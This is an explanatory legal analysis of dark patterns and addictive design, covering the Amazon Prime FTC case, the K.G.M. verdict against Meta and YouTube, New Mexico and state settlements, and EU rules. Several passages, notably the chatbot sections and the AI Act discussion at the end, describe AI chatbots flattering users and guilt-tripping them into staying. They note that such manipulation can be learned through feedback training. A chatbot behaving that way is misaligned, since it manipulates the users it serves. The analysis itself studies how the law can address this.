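On 17 September 2025 Judge John Chun ruled on the points that he thought no reasonable jury could decide differently. He held that ROSCA applies to Prime and that Amazon had broken the law's first requirement by collecting billing information before disclosing the terms. He reached this conclusion from the order of the pages alone, without having to consider what anyone at Amazon intended or whether any customer was confused.

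The judge left the rest to a trial. He wrote that a jury could find the disclosures unclear, since Amazon called Prime "FREE" four times on one page, but could also believe Amazon's experts. A jury could likewise decide either way on consent. On cancellation, Amazon had evidence that customers could complete the Iliad process and that they could also cancel by telephone, e-mail or online chat. The FTC answered that customers very rarely used those other methods. The judge thought this relevant because a method is hardly simple if customers do not know about it.

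The FTC had also sued three executives, whose liability depended on what each knew and what he controlled. Judge Chun held that two of them, Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, would be personally liable for any violations the FTC proved against Amazon. Both had run Prime and had repeatedly received reports of its problems. A memorandum to Ghani said that some members "were not aware when they signed up". Both men testified that they had not meant to break the law, but nothing else in the record supported this, and the judge gave it little weight.

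The case against the third executive, Russell Grandinetti, was less clear. In 2019 he attended a meeting about a document stating that "customers sign up without knowing they did". The FTC alleged that he told staff to improve the sign-up pages only "while not hurting signups". But the Prime organisation did not report to him directly until 2021, and about 30,000 people worked under him. The judge left his liability for the jury.

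Amazon settled eight days later, so no jury decided any of these questions. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Final Order* (2025) requires the company to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. Amazon neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations. Lindsay and Ghani were also parties to the settlement, but Grandinetti was not. The money judgments are against Amazon alone. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million consumers.

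Under the refund rules, low use of Prime counts as evidence that a customer did not mean to join. Amazon had to repay membership fees automatically, up to $51, to anyone who joined through one of the disputed pages between June 2019 and June 2025 and used no more than three Prime benefits in any twelve-month period. People who had used up to ten benefits could file a claim. Some low users had surely joined on purpose and then forgotten about it, but low use is a reasonable proxy because interviewing 35 million people is not feasible.

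### Knowledge "fairly implied"

Amazon's state of mind mattered for the $1 billion penalty because the FTC can collect civil penalties for breach of a rule only if the company acted with "actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". A breach of ROSCA counts as a breach of a rule for this purpose, and each one could cost up to $50,120.

The company must know that its conduct is unfair or deceptive and that the rule prohibits it. Knowledge is implied if a reasonable person in the company's position would have known both. This standard is close to negligence, because a company that should have known is treated like one that did. But a company can defend itself by showing that it made a reasonable mistake about the law.

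Amazon said that the FTC had never told it the pages were illegal and that its employees believed the pages complied with the law. The FTC pointed out that it had notified Amazon in March 2021 of an investigation into possible ROSCA violations. In an early reply, Amazon had described its pages in language that closely followed the statute, which suggests that someone at the company had read the law. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington found enough evidence on both sides for a trial, so the case shows which facts can support a finding of implied knowledge, but not which facts are enough to establish it.

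Customer complaints are the most obvious of these facts. Amazon surveyed members who cancelled, and one of the reasons they could give was that they had not meant to sign up. In September 2020 it also estimated how many current subscribers did not know they had subscribed. The public copy of the legal complaint omits the resulting figures. They matter because any company with millions of customers will receive thousands of complaints, and that number means little unless we know what share of customers it represents. Several Amazon employees testified that the share was small.

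Warnings from employees help explain the cause. Researchers reported in 2018 that the enrolment button did not make clear that customers were joining Prime, and that many missed the link to decline. In late 2020 designers and researchers drafted a memorandum about techniques "designed to mislead or trick users". Although employees can be wrong or may exaggerate to win an internal argument, these employees had studied the pages as part of their job, and their account matched what departing customers were saying.

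According to the FTC, when Lindsay was asked about dark patterns, he said that people who unknowingly became members would see what a great programme Prime was and stay. He may well have believed this, but that is no defence to the charge that he knew these customers hadn't agreed to join.

### Tests and reversals

A/B tests can provide stronger evidence, because they compare the design a company used with one it could have used. In 2018 an Amazon team called Project Lucent tested clearer pages on a small group of American customers. It changed "Get FREE two-day shipping" to "Start your 30-day FREE trial", reworded the option to decline as "No Thanks", and moved the price and renewal terms out of the small print. Sign-ups fell. At a meeting that September, the main question was how many sign-ups Amazon was willing to lose to prevent unintended ones. The Prime organisation, which Amazon judged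 largely by subscriber numbers, ended the project.

The fall in sign-ups alone doesn't show whether the missing customers would have joined by accident. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 shoppers join on the old page and 80 on the clearer one. The missing 20 might have joined on the old page without knowing what they were clicking, or they might have joined knowingly but found the plainer button on the new page less tempting. To tell these apart, the company also needs to measure how many members use Prime. If 25 of the 100 members from the old page never use it, but only 6 of the 80 from the new page never do, then the clearer page brings in 19 fewer members who don't use the service and only one fewer who does. A company that has seen both sets of numbers can hardly claim it didn't know the old page's effect.

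An A/B test therefore shows only that the company knew the results it measured. If managers saw only sign-ups, they knew only that one page sold more subscriptions. Amazon also had the cancellation surveys, the customer service records and its researchers' explanations.

The most damaging allegation is that Amazon fixed the pages and then undid the fix. In September 2020 it added a proper "No thanks" button, showed the price outside the terms and conditions, and put "Prime" or "Free Trial" on the enrolment button. Subscriptions fell, and by November it was clear that Prime would miss its financial goals. Lindsay and Ghani met other executives on 3 December and, the FTC says, decided to make the return to the older pages permanent. A month later Ghani wrote to Lindsay that the September changes were near the "minimum bar" of what they had wanted to improve.

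Ignorance does not easily explain this sequence. Amazon had built the clearer version and used it with real customers, so it knew that the version was feasible and what effects it had. An innocent company might withdraw a new page because it put off willing buyers, but would be less likely to do so if its executives regarded the changes as close to the minimum, as Ghani's later e-mail suggests Amazon's did. Even so, the reversal is better evidence of knowledge than of purpose, because Amazon may have wanted only the revenue and tolerated the accidental enrolments that came with it.

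The FTC used similar evidence in 2022 against Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. Players could buy an item by pressing one button, sometimes while trying to wake the game from sleep mode or just look at the item. The FTC alleged that Epic ignored more than a million complaints about unwanted charges, as well as employees' warnings that "huge" numbers of players were affected. It also alleged that Epic used internal tests to make the cancel and refund features harder to find. Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds. The FTC charged the billing as an unfair practice, which it could prove without showing what Epic knew, but the complaints and warnings made it hard for Epic to claim that the unwanted charges surprised it.

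Outsiders usually see such records only if a company hands them over or somebody leaks them. The FTC says that for the first year of its investigation it searched the files of only eight people, whom Amazon had proposed. In March 2022 Business Insider published leaked material about Prime, and the FTC realised how much it had not received.

### Measuring what a design does

An investigator without company records can still run an experiment. The best-known ones are in Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz's *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). In the first, they asked almost 2,000 American adults about privacy, then falsely told them that they now had a data protection plan that would cost money after a free period. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three ways to decline.

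The control group could accept or decline, and 11.3 per cent accepted. The mild version showed people a button for accepting, marked as recommended, and another for "other options". Those who chose the second had to say that they did not want to protect their data. Acceptance rose to 25.8 per cent. The aggressive version added pages of information that people could not leave until a timer ran out, followed by a confusingly worded question, and 41.9 per cent accepted. Because people were assigned to the versions at random, the design must have caused nearly all of the difference. Raising the monthly price from $2.99 to $8.99 had no significant effect, which suggests that many people were not weighing up the plan.

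A second experiment, with a larger sample, tested individual techniques. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked especially well, while messages urging people to act now did not increase sign-ups.

The aggressive version made people noticeably angrier than the control version did, but the mild version more than doubled acceptance without doing so. An investigator who counts complaints will therefore tend to miss designs that raise acceptance without angering people. A company that receives few complaints cannot conclude that its customers knew what they were agreeing to.

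These effects are large, but an effect of any size shows only that a design works. We know that Luguri and Strahilevitz designed their pages to manipulate people because they said so. A shop could get the same results from a template that its designer copied from a competitor without much thought, or by letting software try twenty versions of a page and keep whichever sells most. Nguyen points out that A/B tests and learning algorithms let companies refine such patterns quickly. The winning page may then be manipulative even though nobody chose it for that reason or looked at it closely. A large effect is therefore about equally probable whether or not anyone intended it, which makes the likelihood ratio close to one. The company's response after learning of the effect is better evidence of intent.

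### A product without a fixed screen

An investigator can print the Prime pages and show them to a jury. A chatbot has no equivalent set of pages, because it composes a new reply for each user and may answer the same question differently tomorrow. One alarming conversation shows what the model can do but not how often it does it. To establish a pattern, an investigator has to collect or generate many conversations and count how many contain flattery, or a plea to stay after the user says goodbye.

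The internal records of Amazon and chatbot companies are more alike than their products. Chatbot companies compare versions of a model on real users, as OpenAI did before it released a notably flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, and they can measure how long people talk and how often they return. They also receive complaints and warnings from staff. They can usually restore an earlier version, much as Amazon could restore an earlier page. If a company measures more flattery in one version, sees that it also keeps users longer, and releases it anyway, a court could infer knowledge much as it could from Amazon's tests.

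The penalty standard transfers less easily. A chatbot company that sells renewing subscriptions has to follow ROSCA, but ROSCA does not cover flattery. The FTC would need a rule that covers flattery before it could use implied knowledge to seek civil penalties for it.

Usage figures are also harder to interpret for chatbots. Inactivity was useful evidence against Amazon because people who had joined Prime by accident, or had failed to cancel, often did not use it. A person who stays in a conversation because a chatbot made her feel guilty about leaving is using the product, and in the company's records she looks like someone who is enjoying it. The company could tell them apart by asking users a day later whether they were glad they had stayed, or by testing a version that doesn't make users feel guilty about leaving and seeing whether they still come back.

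## Instagram and YouTube: juries judge features that hold attention

In the lawsuits against social media companies, the sign that something had gone wrong was young people who could not stop using the products, whereas in the Amazon case it was members who never used Prime. A 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., or Kaley, was the first to bring such a claim before an American jury. She sued Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube. According to Dazed, she testified that she became addicted to YouTube at six and to Instagram at nine. By ten she was depressed and had begun to harm herself. By 13 her therapist had diagnosed social phobia and body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance.

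Thousands of people have brought similar suits, and hers was one of three test cases meant to show both sides how a jury would respond. She also sued TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, but they settled before the trial.

### A negligence case

Two years earlier, Judge Carolyn Kuhl had ruled on the plaintiffs' joint complaint, which contained thirteen claims, including strict liability for defective design (Los Angeles Superior Court, *Social Media Cases*, 2023). She held that social media platforms are not "products" under product liability law, which ended the strict liability claims. She let a negligence claim continue, along with a claim that Meta had fraudulently concealed risks.

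*Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026) describes the plaintiff's lawyers as treating Instagram and YouTube like defectively designed goods. That is a fair account of their strategy, but the jurors decided whether the companies had been negligent and did not apply either of California's tests for a defective product.

According to the complaint, the companies used endless feeds, notifications and unpredictably timed rewards such as likes to keep children on their platforms. They allegedly made the rewards unpredictable because this forms stronger habits. More time on the platforms meant more advertising revenue. The plaintiffs also listed safer designs, including effective parental controls and default limits on the length and frequency of sessions.

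Some of the allegations concerned what the companies had measured. Snapchat counts the consecutive days on which two friends message each other and calls this a Streak. In a 2018 survey by Snap's own researchers, more than a third of users said it was extremely or very important to keep a Streak going, and some called the stress of doing so "intolerable". The complaint also alleged that time on Snapchat rose by over 200 per cent after Snap introduced an endless video feed. The survey is better evidence that Snap knew about harm, because users described the stress in their answers. No jury weighed this evidence in K.G.M.'s case, because Snap had settled.

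### Separating a feature from its content

The companies' main legal defence was Section 230, the 1996 statute that shields online services from liability as publishers of other people's content. If a stranger's video persuades a girl to starve herself, she generally cannot sue YouTube for carrying it. Without that protection, a service hosting millions of posts would have a strong reason to delete anything that might lead to a lawsuit, including a lot of lawful speech.

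Meta argued that K.G.M.'s claim was about posts, and that infinite scroll, which keeps loading posts so that the user never reaches the bottom, had merely led her to look at them. Kuhl rejected this argument in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025). She reasoned that a feature that impels someone to keep viewing harmful content can itself cause harm, and that its maker can be liable for the harm it causes. She relied on an earlier California appeal decision, which held that Section 230 does not bar a claim merely because the injury would not have happened without somebody else's content. K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll harmed her and that autoplay, which starts the next video without a click, contributed to her addiction. Whether the features had these effects was a question of fact, so it went to the jury.

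The companies also relied on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court had compared a platform's selection and arrangement of posts to an editor's choices. Kuhl thought endless scrolling was different because it affects how people use a platform whatever the posts say.

Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) disputes this distinction between features and content with a thought experiment. It argues that if every video on Instagram showed paint drying, nobody would become addicted, even with the same scrolling, autoplay and notifications, so the features cannot be harmful in themselves.

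The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose, with invented figures, that a teenager spends the following number of minutes on an app each evening:

| | Endless feed with autoplay | Feed that stops after each page |
|---|---:|---:|
| Videos she enjoys | 180 | 110 |
| Paint drying | 2 | 2 |

When the videos show paint drying, the design makes no difference to how long she watches, as Techdirt expects. When she enjoys the videos, the design adds 70 minutes, even though the videos are the same in both columns. Her lawyers can base a negligence claim on those 70 minutes without objecting to any video. A design can cause harm even if it does so only with videos people enjoy, just as weak brakes can cause a crash even though they harm nobody in a parked car.

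The distinction is harder to apply to some injuries than to others. If a child loses sleep because of the extra 70 minutes, it hardly matters what she was watching. Distress about her appearance is more likely to depend on whose faces and bodies she saw. Kuhl had noticed this difficulty in 2023, when some allegations blamed eating disorders on the platforms' design and others blamed the posts. K.G.M.'s jury awarded one sum for all her injuries, so nobody can tell how much of it was for harm she would have suffered whatever posts she saw.

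Recommendation systems are harder still, because they hold attention by choosing content. The jurors' instructions, as Calvert quotes them, ruled out liability for "recommending any third-party content" or for allowing it to appear. Jurors could hold a company liable only for a feature or activity that was part of the platform's design or operation. They could therefore count autoplay against YouTube, but not the choice of the next video, even though both are part of the same software.

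Chatbot makers have a weaker claim to Section 230 immunity because their own models generate the replies. Whether those replies are protected speech is a separate dispute.

### Causation and the companies' defence

The trial lasted five weeks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified, so the jurors heard from people with the power to change the product. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the plaintiff's lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which they said could lead to longer and less intentional use.

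Clyde & Co's *Navigating the first-instance Judgments in Social Media Addiction Litigation* quotes Meta's response that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". K.G.M. had been exposed to domestic abuse as a young child, which can make later mental illness more likely. Calvert quotes a Wall Street Journal editorial that makes this point and adds that most children who use social media do not develop severe problems. Google also argued that YouTube is a streaming service, not social media.

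The parties disputed whether these features can cause such injuries in anyone and whether they had injured K.G.M. On the first question, K.G.M.'s expert witness, Bagot, concluded that they can, and Kuhl allowed the testimony over the companies' objections. On the second, much of the evidence was K.G.M.'s own account. She had testified before trial that social media "contributed to" her anxiety and depression and made her more insecure.

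Under California law, she had to show that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, but it did not have to be the only one. A troubled childhood might even strengthen her case, if it made her more susceptible to compulsive use and the companies should have expected some users to be vulnerable. But it also makes it harder to know how she would have fared without the apps. An experiment on thousands of teenagers could measure the average effect of autoplay and still leave its effect on one person uncertain. I think reasonable jurors could have disagreed about causation more easily than about anything else they had to decide.

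The warning claim also had a causation problem. K.G.M. had not read Instagram's terms of service before opening her accounts, and Meta argued that she would have missed a warning too. Her side answered that a useful warning would be large and prominent. Her mother testified that she would "have never given K.G.M. a phone" had she known of the dangers, which she learned about from a television programme long after her daughter had started using the apps. Kuhl thought this testimony was enough for a jury to consider, although people often say such things in hindsight.

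### The verdict of 25 March 2026

The first question on Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) is whether Meta was negligent "in the design or operation of Instagram", and the jury answered yes. It gave the same answer about Google's platform on the court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). Reports disagree on this point. Exlitem, for example, wrongly reports that jurors found neither company negligent in designing or operating its platform and based liability only on the missing warnings.

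The jurors answered yes to all seven questions about each company. Two concerned design or operation: whether the company was negligent, and whether its negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The other five concerned warnings. The jurors found that each company:

1. knew or should have known that its platform was dangerous, or likely to be, when a minor used it in a foreseeable way;
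2. knew or should have known that users would not realise this;
3. failed to warn adequately;
4. did less than a reasonable platform operator, who would have given a warning or instructions for safe use;
5. thereby substantially contributed to K.G.M.'s harm.

Good Morning America reports that ten of the twelve jurors sided with the plaintiff on every question, which is enough for a verdict in a Californian civil case. The jury set compensatory damages at $3 million and held Meta responsible for 70 per cent and YouTube for 30 per cent. It added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026).

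Meta's share of the whole award was therefore $4.2 million. The company made about $60 billion in profit in 2025, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). At that rate, it earns $4.2 million in under forty minutes. The amount matters because of all the other plaintiffs waiting to bring similar cases.

### From negligence to malice

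None of the seven questions required the jury to find that Meta or Google wanted children to become addicted. On design, jurors compared each company's conduct with that of a reasonable operator. On warnings, they could answer yes if the company "should" have known of the danger. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) write in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* that the jury decided the companies had designed their platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. That wording suggests the jury found that the companies acted on purpose, which the negligence questions did not require.

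Punitive damages did require a worse state of mind. Jurors had to say on the *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct* whether K.G.M. had proved by clear and convincing evidence that each company acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". They answered yes for both companies but did not have to specify which of the three they had found, though many people call this a finding of malice.

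When Kuhl later upheld the award against Meta, she cited substantial evidence of "a willful and conscious disregard for the rights and safety of its minor users". Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026) quotes this passage; the organisation represented K.G.M. Her wording closely follows the part of California's definition of malice that does not require intent to injure, so the finding is nearer to recklessness than to purpose. Kuhl also wrote that there was substantial evidence that Google had put profit ahead of its young users' safety.

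An invented example shows how the proof might differ. A video company's test finds that autoplay keeps teenagers watching for an extra half hour a night. Doctors have already published research on lost sleep, so a careful company would investigate, and failing to do so could be negligence. If the company instead surveys those teenagers, and many reply that they are exhausted and have tried to stop, it knows about the harm. If its researchers then propose switching autoplay off for minors at night, and a senior executive refuses because viewing would fall, a jury could find conscious disregard. As with the bedtime drink, the product is the same in both cases, and only what people at the company know and decide has changed.

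Internal records and senior witnesses therefore matter much more for punitive damages than for negligence. A plaintiff whose only evidence is the product and its effects may be able to show that the maker took too little care, but would struggle to show that anyone consciously ignored the danger.

### The June ruling and the appeal

Both companies asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. They argued that jurors had heard evidence about content that Section 230 and the First Amendment should have kept out. She refused on 9 June 2026. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Meta's design features had caused K.G.M.'s harms "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". She similarly found evidence that YouTube's features could maximise engagement "to the point of creating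 addiction".

A judge who finds "substantial evidence" for a verdict is saying only that a reasonable jury could have reached it. She might have decided differently herself, and another jury could find for the companies on the same evidence.

Meta and then YouTube filed notices of appeal in July and will present their arguments in later filings. Appeal judges usually defer to a jury on the facts but decide for themselves what a statute means, so the companies' best chance is probably Section 230. If the appeal court decides that infinite scroll is simply a way of publishing other people's posts, it could throw out the verdict without disputing the jury's findings about what happened to K.G.M.

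The speech argument is also serious. Calvert quotes the constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, who points out that novels and television series use cliffhangers to keep people reading and watching. If designing something to hold attention were enough for liability, most of the entertainment industry would be at risk. The verdict doesn't go that far, since the jury also had to find carelessness and harm. But those are questions of degree, and a cautious publisher may not want to leave them to a jury. Kuhl's answer is that the features work the same way whatever the content. That argument is stronger for autoplay than it would be for a cliffhanger, because a cliffhanger is part of the story.

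Claims about design can also cover features that have little to do with attention. New Mexico asked for a court order preventing minors from sending encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* finds that part of the litigation more worrying than the claims about infinite scroll and streaks. Encryption can hide a predator, but it also protects a teenager's private conversations, so a court that treats it as a careless design choice has to weigh a considerable benefit against the harm.

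Later cases have resolved little so far. YouTube reached a confidential settlement in June with the plaintiff in another Los Angeles test case. Meta settled the second test case in October during jury selection, which left Snap as the only defendant. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a California appeals court refused in November to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts. Institutions that bear some of the cost of children's distress may therefore find it harder to sue than the children do.

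### New Mexico: deception and nuisance

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. State investigators had gone undercover to show that predators used the platforms to find victims, according to the ABA Journal. The state also presented internal messages and documents as evidence that Meta had repeatedly ignored warnings. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* reports that the jurors took less than a day to impose the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation. The total was $375 million, which works out to 75,000 violations.

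Clyde & Co describes the violations as wilful, which is more serious than the negligence in K.G.M.'s case. The internal documents could be compared with the company's public statements, as in the tobacco case. Section 230 is less of an obstacle to a deception claim, because a company's safety assurances are its own words.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the state's claim that Meta was a public nuisance, meaning that it unreasonably interfered with the health or safety of the community, and in August he ruled that it was. WPLG's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that he compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to their pollution. The comparison emphasises effects, and it fits a business that wants the attention but not the harm, since a factory owner rarely wants the pollution. Biedscheid ordered protective measures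 and a further $567 million, bringing the total to $942 million. Moon's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million* (2026) says the additional money will help fund state programmes. A $25 billion judgment against Meta in New Mexico that October came from a separate case about data privacy.

### The settlement with the states

Other states had sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of encouraging compulsive use, misleading the public about the risks and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. In June 2026 a federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to dismiss the claims before trial because Meta's alleged deception, its designs and its knowledge of underage users were all in dispute. The states relied heavily on Meta's internal research and communications, according to EPIC, a privacy organisation. Arturo Béjar, who had worked on child safety at Meta,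 was among the witnesses when the trial began in Oakland that August.

Meta settled in the second week of the trial. The main agreement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, is worth up to $17.1 billion. At least $12.1 billion of that is guaranteed over ten years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026), and the other $5 billion depends on what Meta's competitors do. Meta (2026) says it will owe the contingent part only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and each pay a matching sum. Meta's own figures are higher, about $12.7 billion guaranteed and $5.3 billion contingent, apparently because they include Texas, which settled separately for more than $1 billion.

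JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement on the day the parties announced it. For users under 18 in the participating states, Meta must make these changes to Instagram and Facebook:

- a limit of two hours a day across both apps, which only a parent can lift
- a block between midnight and 6 a.m., also under a parent's control
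- muted notifications at night and during school hours, with exceptions for direct messages and security alerts
- prompts after every 15 minutes of continuous use
- hidden counts of likes by default, and no cosmetic surgery filters
- a choice of a feed that is not personalised, and a way to turn off autoplay
- stronger checks on users' ages

The first item is close to the default session limits that the Los Angeles plaintiffs proposed in 2023. Meta's agreement to it suggests that such a limit is feasible, but not that Meta was careless to omit it earlier. Courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement as proof of earlier negligence, because companies might otherwise delay such improvements.

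The agreement changes little about the features at the centre of K.G.M.'s case. Autoplay stays on unless a teenager or parent switches it off. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, points out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) that infinite scroll is among the features the agreement leaves alone. The time limit may matter more than a redesigned feed would, because it will stop a two-hour session whatever kept the user scrolling, but it doesn't help a 14-year-old whom Meta's age checks mistake for an adult.

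An independent auditor will review Meta's compliance every year for five years and report to a committee of state attorneys general. The auditor can interview staff and examine internal documents and raw data. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but other recommendations are not binding. The states will publish summaries of the findings. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, expects the full reports to remain confidential, which would leave parents and researchers unable to check the data themselves.

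Individuals and school districts keep any claims they had against Meta. The agreement also states that it does not set a legal standard of care outside the participating jurisdictions, so a plaintiff elsewhere cannot simply cite the two-hour limit as the least a careful company would do.

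## European law: rules that look at effect as well as purpose

The jury in Los Angeles had to find Meta careless before it could award K.G.M. anything. European authorities can often act without proving carelessness, because several EU laws prohibit a practice for its effect on people's decisions. Under those laws, the company's intent matters mainly when an authority sets the penalty.

### Unfair practices and a Hungarian cable bill

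The oldest of these laws is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace it, describes it as a general safety net. The directive covers what traders do before, during and after a sale, and applies to any trader who targets EU consumers, wherever the trader is based.

Under the directive's general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour, or is likely to distort it materially. Professional diligence is roughly the care and honesty that people may expect of a trader. A practice materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs the consumer's ability to make an informed decision and so causes her to take a "transactional decision" that she would not have taken otherwise. Transactional decisions include whether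 to buy, pay for, keep or give up a product.

The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, so an advertisement that would fool only a very gullible person is usually lawful. In 2024 the Court of Justice accepted that even this consumer may have cognitive biases that impair her decisions. If a practice is likely to distort only the decisions of people who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this, the authority considers the average member of that group instead.

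Misleading practices have a separate test, which the Court of Justice explained in its 2015 UPC Magyarország ruling. A Hungarian cable subscriber asked his provider, UPC, when his paid period ended so that he could cancel from then. UPC gave him a date a month too late. He cancelled from that date, and UPC charged him for the extra weeks. The consumer authority fined the company 25,000 forints, less than €100. UPC argued that one clerical error affecting one customer was not an unfair practice.

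The Court ruled that UPC's error was a misleading practice. It did not matter that the error was unintentional, that it cost the customer little or that he could have worked out the right date himself. The authority also did not have to show that UPC had fallen short of professional diligence, because a misleading practice is unfair even without such a failing. The directive also lets authorities stop a practice without proof of intention, negligence or actual loss. But the judges said that, when choosing the penalty, a national authority could consider whether the conduct was deliberate, how often it happened and how much harm it did.

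A chatbot that gives a subscriber the wrong renewal date would repeat what happened in the UPC case. Italy's competition authority has already used these consumer rules against the Chinese company DeepSeek over its warnings about invented answers.

Sycophancy fits the directive less well, because the distorted decision has to concern a product that the trader promotes or supplies. If a chatbot congratulates a woman on giving up her prescribed medicine, she may have made a terrible decision, but it concerned her medicine rather than the trader's product, the chatbot.

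Engagement hooks fit these rules better because the Commission has for some years treated continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposed replacement would write this reading into the law. Making a user feel guilty for leaving a companion chatbot could then be an aggressive practice if the pressure significantly impairs her freedom of choice, which one sad message probably would not do. The authority would not have to find the tangible injury that the FTC usually looks for, because a distorted decision is enough.

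### Article 25 and the TikTok findings

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, bars online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The Act's preamble describes dark patterns as doing this "either on purpose or in effect".

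In December 2025 the Commission applied the article to the social network X, fining it €120 million, partly because its blue tick deceived users. The tick had once shown that the company had checked who was behind an account, but by then anyone could buy one. Two months earlier, the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta used dark patterns in the process for reporting illegal content on Facebook and Instagram.

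Article 25 has two large gaps, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. The article covers only online platforms, which the Digital Services Act defines as services that store users' content and spread it to the public, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that answers one person in private. It also excludes any practice that the 2005 directive or EU data protection law already covers, and together those laws cover most commercial manipulation.

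The Commission's cases on addictive design therefore rely mainly on Articles 34 and 35, which apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their providers must assess the systemic risks from the design of these services, including foreseeable harm to users' mental health, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them.

On 6 February 2026 the Commission published preliminary findings that TikTok had broken these rules. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's view that infinite scroll "rewards" users with new videos and can put them into "autopilot mode". The Commission's evidence included TikTok's own risk assessments and internal data, published research, and interviews with specialists in behavioural addiction. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive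 use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It also said users could easily dismiss the app's screen-time reminders. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

The Commission made further findings in July, when it criticised TikTok's protection of minors, and on 6 November, when it turned to the For You feed, which recommends more of whatever a user has watched. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes the Commission's concern that the feed may lead users into long runs of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that TikTok had identified some of these risks itself, but the Commission thought the company had not analysed them properly or set adequate safeguards.

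The TikTok findings are all preliminary. TikTok may examine the evidence and reply, and only a final decision can lead to a fine, which could reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. Meta's case began in May 2024, when the Commission opened an inquiry into whether Facebook and Instagram exploit children's inexperience and encourage addictive behaviour. In November 2026 Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* listed Meta and TikTok among the companies under investigation.

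Articles 34 and 35 of the Act concern how well a company studied and reduced foreseeable risks. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, was therefore a little too broad when she said in February that the Act makes platforms "responsible for the effects they can have on their users". The standard in these articles is close to negligence, except that failing to investigate is itself a breach. In American lawsuits, internal research has often been the plaintiffs' best evidence, which gives a cautious company a reason not to do any, but a large platform in Europe has to investigate.

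A chatbot that searches the web could come under Articles 34 and 35 as a very large search engine. Article 25 would still not apply to it.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2025 and covers chatbots of any size. Breaches carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's guidelines on the article are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what it means. A sycophantic chatbot would have to meet every condition in the article to be prohibited.

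The system must use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Flattery is not subliminal, because the user can read it, so it would have to be purposefully manipulative or deceptive. "Purposefully" seems to require the highest degree of fault, and a developer who never wanted a flattering model would say that it had no such purpose.

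The Commission's guidelines take a wider view, considering what a technique objectively aims to do and accepting that a system may manipulate people even if nobody at the company intended it. The system may have learned to manipulate from its training data, or because manipulation earned high ratings in feedback training, which is close to the usual account of sycophancy. A company could fairly reply that the word "purposefully" must exclude some cases, and that courts should read a prohibition with such large fines narrowly. The question of purpose is probably the weakest point in any case against a flattering chatbot.

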